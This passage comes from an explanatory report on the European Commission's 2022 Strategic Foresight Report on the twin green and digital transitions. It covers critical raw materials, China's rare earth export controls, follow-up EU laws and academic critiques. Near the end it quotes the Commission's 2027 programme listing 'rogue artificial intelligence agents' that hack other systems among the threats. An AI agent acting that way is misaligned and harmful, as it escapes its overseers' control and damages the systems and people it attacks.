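| Imports | No more than 65% of any material from one non-EU country | Over the limit for boron, lithium, magnesium, gallium and magnet rare earths |

The benchmarks are not binding, and the European Court of Auditors found no document explaining how the Commission chose them. The first three are averages across materials, so the EU could reach the 10% mining benchmark without producing any rare earths, and it was already close to doing so.

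To increase supply, the Commission selects "strategic projects", which get faster permits and help finding finance but no dedicated EU money. It chose 61 in the EU and 14 elsewhere from the first 170 applications. The auditors examined 19 of the chosen projects and found that 16 had not progressed beyond preliminary studies. Six were due to reach full capacity only after 2030, one of them in 2039. The three most advanced projects would probably have gone ahead without strategic status. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, only 16 of the 27 national governments had set up the single office for permits that the Act requires.

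The EU signed 14 raw materials partnerships between 2021 and June 2025, but they have not yet made much difference to its supply. From 2020 to 2024, its imports from the partner countries fell for 13 of the materials the European Court of Auditors examined, rose for 13 and did not change for one. Cobalt imports fell by 66% and lithium imports by 18%. The war in Ukraine, which is a partner, explains some of the decline, and many of the agreements are too recent to have led to a working mine. But the Commission does not measure the agreements' effect on supply, so it cannot tell which of them are worth copying.

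### China's export controls

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets. The European Chamber of Commerce in China collected information from 22 European companies that August and September. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Chinese authorities had approved 19 of the companies' 141 applications, and 121 urgent ones were still pending. The sample is small, and companies with problems may have been more likely to reply. Even so, this was the kind of disruption the Commission had wanted to prepare for in 2022, and the European Economic and Social Committee had requested a scenario for such a disruption.

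China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, when it supplied over 90% of the world's total, and prices soared. The Communication's percentages show only that a supplier could cut exports, so it would have been more persuasive if it had mentioned that China had already done so.

China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them as part of a deal with the United States. It has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while it negotiates a wider trade agreement with Washington, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). European manufacturers therefore depend partly on talks that the EU does not take part in. The April 2025 licences remain in force, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

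Mines and refineries take too long to build to help in such a crisis, but a stockpile can keep factories running for months. The European Commission returned to that idea in its RESourceEU action plan of December 2025. The plan's main proposal, summarised in the IEA's *RESourceEU Action Plan*, is a European Critical Raw Materials Centre that would manage stockpiles and joint purchases from 2026. The plan would also keep more scrap in Europe. The trade publication Mining Journal reported a planned ban, from September 2026, on exporting waste lithium-ion batteries to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

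Leichthammer (2025), in *Critical Raw Materials*, judged that the plan could relieve a few bottlenecks, such as those in magnets and batteries, but would not yet change the EU's dependence much. He noted that joint purchasing was still only an intention and that the EU had to deal with its lack of refining capacity.

The centre has also made slow progress. The Commission was still collecting evidence on its design in the summer of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches public consultation on first European Critical Raw Materials Centre* (2026). On 20 October, members of the European Parliament voted to make it an independent agency with its own budget, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push export controls, €2b centre to secure critical resources* (2026). The EU was still deciding what kind of body should handle stockpiling and joint purchasing more than four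 years after the Commission recommended them.

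## What are the ten areas for action, and what came of them?

The Communication ends with ten areas where the Commission thinks the EU should act. The list below keeps the Communication's order and gives the most concrete proposals in each area.

1. Resilience and open strategic autonomy: replace fossil fuels with green energy, find more suppliers in the meantime, and build storage for new fuels such as renewable hydrogen.
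2. Green and digital diplomacy: help to pay for clean power lines and secure 5G networks in partner countries, especially in Africa and the EU's neighbourhood, and offer the EU's carbon market as a model.
3. Critical supplies, chiefly the raw materials discussed above.
4. Social and regional cohesion: strengthen social protection, help workers to change jobs, and bring fast internet to rural areas.
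5. Education and skills: spend much more on lifelong learning, and make it easier for workers to move between sectors.
6. Investment: complete the EU's banking and capital markets unions so that private savings can finance both transitions, which need nearly €650 billion a year more up to 2030.
7. Monitoring: create an EU framework for measuring what digital technology saves and what it consumes, and measure wellbeing as well as GDP.
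8. Regulation: remove administrative obstacles, protect consumers from greenwashing and planned obsolescence, and use AI in preparing laws.
9. Standards: make durable, repairable design normal for all products.
10. Cybersecurity and data sharing: agree common security benchmarks for products, and settle who owns data and who is liable when it changes hands.

None of the ten areas has its own deadline, budget or responsible body. The €650 billion a year is an estimate of what governments and companies together would have to add to their existing investment. That is more than twice what was available from the EU's long-term budget and pandemic recovery fund, which came to €2.018 trillion over seven years, or about €288 billion a year.

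### Measures already under way in June 2022

The EU has since passed laws in several of these areas, but most of those laws were already in progress when the Communication appeared.

| Measure | Area | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries Regulation | 9 | Proposal, December 2020 | Law since 2023; digital passports due from February 2027 |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | 10 | Proposal, December 2020 | Law since December 2022 |
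| European Green Digital Coalition | 7 | Launch, March 2021 | Method for calculating carbon savings, 2024 |
| Data centre reporting | 7 | Proposal, July 2021 | Law since 2023; first reports due September 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 10 | Announcement, September 2021; proposal, September 2022 | Law since 2024; main duties due from December 2027 |
| Data Act | 10 | Proposal, February 2022 | In application since September 2025 |
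| Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation | 9 | Proposal, March 2022 | Law since July 2024 |

The Commission openly cites several of its own pending proposals in the endnotes. The Communication calls for an "all-hazards EU framework" to protect critical infrastructure, but Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement on such a law the day before it was published.

It is therefore hard to show that the Communication influenced any of these measures. A citation in a later proposal would be weak evidence, because officials routinely cite earlier Commission papers. A measure that no earlier document had planned would be better evidence, if there were also an account of how the foresight work led to it.

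The wellbeing indicators in area seven come closest. The European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Report 2023* (2023) states that work on these indicators began as a follow-up to past foresight reports. One pilot adjusted GDP per person for life expectancy, which raised the projected 2040 figure by 15.5% for the EU, 12.0% for the United States and 1.3% for India. The Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) describes its wellbeing dashboard as mature enough to use in evaluating policies and deciding on investments. This is the Commission's own account, and it credits several foresight reports rather than the 2022 report alone.

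### Energy imports

The EU's energy imports rose from 56% of its supply in 2021 to 63% in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, then fell to 58% in 2023, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The EU was therefore no less dependent on imports than before the war, but its suppliers had changed more. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 45% in 2021 to 19% in 2024, and the United States replaced much of the difference with liquefied gas.

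The European Commission estimated in 2025 that stronger energy security could cut spending on imported fossil fuels by €2.8 trillion between 2031 and 2050, or about €140 billion a year, compared with the average for 2011–2020. But in November 2026 it was still dealing with high energy prices. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promises voluntary joint purchasing schemes, considers a new market mechanism to support heat pumps, and backs a proposal to postpone some obligations under the Methane Regulation, which limits leaks from oil, gas and coal operations. The Communication presents energy security and climate policy as supporting each other, but in this case the Commission chose to relax a climate rule.

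### Measuring what digital technology saves and uses

The EU now has parts of the measuring framework that the Commission wanted, including one from industry. *The EU's twin transitions towards sustainability and digital leadership* (2024), an article in the journal Regional Studies, describes how the heads of 26 technology companies formed the European Green Digital Coalition. In 2024 the coalition published a method for calculating a digital product's net effect on carbon emissions, which is the emissions it avoids minus those from making and running it. The avoided emissions depend on a guess about what customers would have done without the product. Coalition members sell such products, so they have a reason to overestimate the emissions avoided.

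The other part is compulsory. The revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use, their use of renewable power and how much waste heat they reuse. The Communication cites the 2021 proposal for this directive, but only to support a point about buildings.

Together, the two parts do not provide the balance that the Commission had in mind. The coalition's method covers carbon for individual products, and the directive covers energy and water for individual data centres. Data centre reports leave out phones and networks, and neither part measures the minerals and rare earths that the Communication wanted the framework to include.

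### Products, data and cybersecurity

The Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation lets the Commission require products to last longer, be easier to repair and carry a digital passport. Buyers and recyclers can scan a code to open the passport, which lists the product's materials and repair information. The Commission has to write separate rules for each group of products before the requirements apply. Its first plan, from April 2025, gives priority to steel, aluminium, textiles, furniture, mattresses and tyres. A separate law requires passports for batteries from an earlier date. The Commission had proposed battery passports for the EU eighteen months before the Communication suggested that a global battery standard "could require a digital passport".

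Under the Data Act, people who use a connected machine have a right to the data it generates. A farmer can pass a tractor's data to an independent mechanic, for example. This right helps with the loss of control over data described earlier. It also addresses an obstacle described in the Regional Studies article, that companies hold back data they consider commercially sensitive. The Act still lets manufacturers protect trade secrets, so some disputes will continue.

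The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to design them securely and fix weaknesses after sale. It is the only one of the seven measures in the table that the Commission formally proposed after the Communication. But the proposal came eleven weeks later, and Ursula von der Leyen had announced it a year earlier, so the Communication could have affected the details at most.

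### AI in EU policymaking

Area eight includes two suggested uses of AI. Officials could use it for forecasting and modelling in impact assessments, which compare the likely costs and benefits of different options before the Commission proposes a law. They could also use it to involve citizens. The Commission gives the example of the digital platform for the Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation that ended in May 2022. Machine translation let participants read and answer each other's ideas in any of the EU's 24 official languages.

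The Commission has since adopted AI for its own work, though mostly for purposes other than forecasting what a law would do. In January 2024 it set out an internal strategy for using AI, and later that year it introduced GPT@EC, which can save staff time by helping them draft and summarise documents.

Destination Earth, a set of digital twins of the planet, is closer to the original idea. The Commission launched it in June 2024 with one model for extreme weather and another for adapting to climate change. A government could use the second to compare flood defences under different levels of warming. The project was already under way in 2022, and the Communication mentions it in an endnote.

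The Commission has also become more worried about AI's effect on public debate. In 2025 it still thought AI could make democratic processes more efficient and inclusive, but it gave more space to deepfakes, fake news and election manipulation. In its 2023 opinion, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) had suggested a simpler way to find out what citizens want, by surveying them on the topics planned for the next foresight report.

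### Does twinning put the environment second?

Kovacic, García Casañas and colleagues (2024), in *The twin green and digital transition*, asked why the EU keeps promoting the twin transitions despite recognised pitfalls. They used interpretative text analysis, closely reading high-level EU policy papers and the plans governments submitted to receive pandemic recovery money to see how the writers framed problems. They conclude that pairing the transitions turns environmental problems into business opportunities for AI, big data and blockchain, and makes environmental policy serve the digital sector.

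Zora Kovacic explains how this happens in *A study says that the twin green and digital transition is putting* (2024), an article from her university, UOC, in Catalonia. She calls it "lamp-posting", which means working on problems that are easy to solve instead of urgent ones. Soil degradation and water pollution get neglected because they are not digital problems. She also sees a conflict between environmental policy, which sets limits, and the digital industry, which assumes that human ingenuity can solve anything.

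Carbon pricing is a counterexample to the supposed conflict, because a cap on emissions is a limit and, as the Communication notes, digital tools can help check that companies respect it. The claim about neglect is harder to test, because text analysis can show what officials emphasise but not how much attention soil or water would have received without twinning. The Communication mentions biodiversity repeatedly, but in its chapter on technologies biodiversity is mostly something for sensors to monitor or digital twins to manage, which fits Kovacic's description.

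The national plans only partly support the argument. Kovacic and colleagues found that governments seemed to use the twin transition label to fund local projects, such as metro extensions and energy-efficient rebuilding after an earthquake. Metro extensions do little for the digital sector. The European Commission calculated that the first 25 plans gave 40% of their money to green goals and 26% to digital ones, with limited attention to using digital technology for the climate. Governments appear to have funded the two transitions separately more than they combined them.

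Kovacic's team wants democratic debate about trade-offs instead of technical solutions. Their example is the Mar Menor, a Spanish lagoon that gained legal personhood after a campaign by activists and academics.

The Commission's case for twinning in the Communication is almost the opposite of this criticism. Digital technology was spreading anyway, until recently with "only limited sustainability considerations", and tying it to the green transition was a way to bring it under environmental policy. The data centre rules are a good example of such control, although the Commission proposed them as part of its energy efficiency policy.

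### Agreement without coordination

The Regional Studies article examines whether the EU's policies on the two transitions fit together. It combines process tracing, which reconstructs how decisions came about, with an analysis of the language in official documents and speeches. It finds much more conceptual coherence (describing the transitions as mutually supportive) than operational coherence (adopting policies that work together).

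The EU's 2020 transport strategy, for example, aims for a 90% cut in the sector's emissions by 2050 and calls digital technology crucial, but gives no details of how AI or 5G would contribute. At least seven Commission departments share responsibility for the relevant policies. National governments have similar problems. Poland's government agreed to phase out coal mining by 2049 but also promised to keep subsidising coal production.

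The article calls the Communication the "only exception" to the EU's habit of ignoring conflicts between the transitions. Its scoring is odd because it defines coherence as a process of reducing contradictions, yet treats the EU's silence about contradictions as a sign of high conceptual coherence. By that standard, the Communication would lower the EU's score by acknowledging the conflicts. The journal received the manuscript in October 2022, and most of the evidence dates from that year or earlier, so the article is a better guide to the situation the Communication addressed than to the Communication's effects.

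The Commission later accepted part of this criticism. In 2025 it said that fragmented technology policy was a problem, and cited the energy consumption of new digital technologies as an example of a trade-off that more coherent policy could manage.

### Industry, regions and workers

The European Economic and Social Committee complained that the Communication did not consider the strategic importance of a strong European industry that creates good jobs. It asked for forecasts of the future of industrial policy. It also wanted a support scheme for businesses and workers modelled on SURE, the EU loans that helped governments pay for shortened working hours during the pandemic. The Committee based its objections on a hearing with civil society organisations and experts, and on its members' own judgement.

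The committee also argued that the digital divide between regions could prevent the EU from reaching its goals. The Communication does recommend better connections for rural areas, so the complaint is about how thoroughly it covers the problem. The committee had a stronger case on working conditions. The Communication mentions hybrid work only once, in passing, in its transport chapter, where it refers to the effect on workers' travel. A single sentence elsewhere says that digitalisation will affect "conditions and patterns of work". Neither passage covers what employers would owe to staff who work from home. The committee was wrong to say that the Communication does not mention cryptocurrencies, since it lists crypto assets among the reasons for rising electricity demand.

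Overall, the committee warned that EU foresight risked becoming "overly economistic", with workers and civil society in a secondary role. However, one of the Commission's ten areas is about social cohesion, and the Commission had written that the twin transitions "will be fair or will not be". Its 2023 report gave social questions far more space, although the Commission had said in 2022 that this edition would be about the EU's global role. The report put people's wellbeing in its title and began its recommendations with a new "social contract", including better protection for people without standard employment. It appeared a few months after the committee's opinion, but that does not prove that the opinion caused the change.

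### The twin transitions after 2022

In the 2023 edition, the European Commission still called the digital transition the "twin" of the green one. It estimated that the green transition would need over €620 billion a year in extra investment and the digital transition at least €125 billion. The total is about 15% more than the 2022 estimate, which the Commission had already said was probably too low.

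The Commission published no Strategic Foresight Report in 2024. Its 2025 report is about resilience. It mentions the green and digital transitions together only in passing, and none of its eight areas for action is about combining them. AI receives much more attention than in 2022. The Commission wants the EU to make sure that developers can build the most advanced AI safely in Europe, to prepare for upheaval in the labour market, and to take a precautionary approach to superintelligence. It also promised that its reports from 2026 onwards would explore alternative scenarios, as the EESC had requested in 2023.

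The 2026 edition is about the EU's long-term role in the world. The Commission announced it at the end of the 2025 report, and in December 2025 it published a note on its plans and asked for comments. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a page from a Norwegian service that follows EU law, lists the report as in preparation.

The Commission's wider priorities have changed as well. According to the European Parliament research service's *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026), almost half of the more than 400 initiatives the present Commission has announced are about prosperity and competitiveness, and one in seven is about defence and security. In its programme for 2027, the Commission calls independence its priority for the economy. It promises, as separate tasks, to keep its climate targets and to review its digital ones. The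 dangers listed in the programme's opening paragraph now include "rogue artificial intelligence agents" that hack other systems, along with Russian attacks and wildfires.

The EEA, the EU's environment agency, still uses the twin transition as a framework. The Commission's newest plans for AI in industry have a different emphasis, covering health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. Energy and buildings, two of the five sectors in the Communication, are not on the list, although they produced 39% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019.
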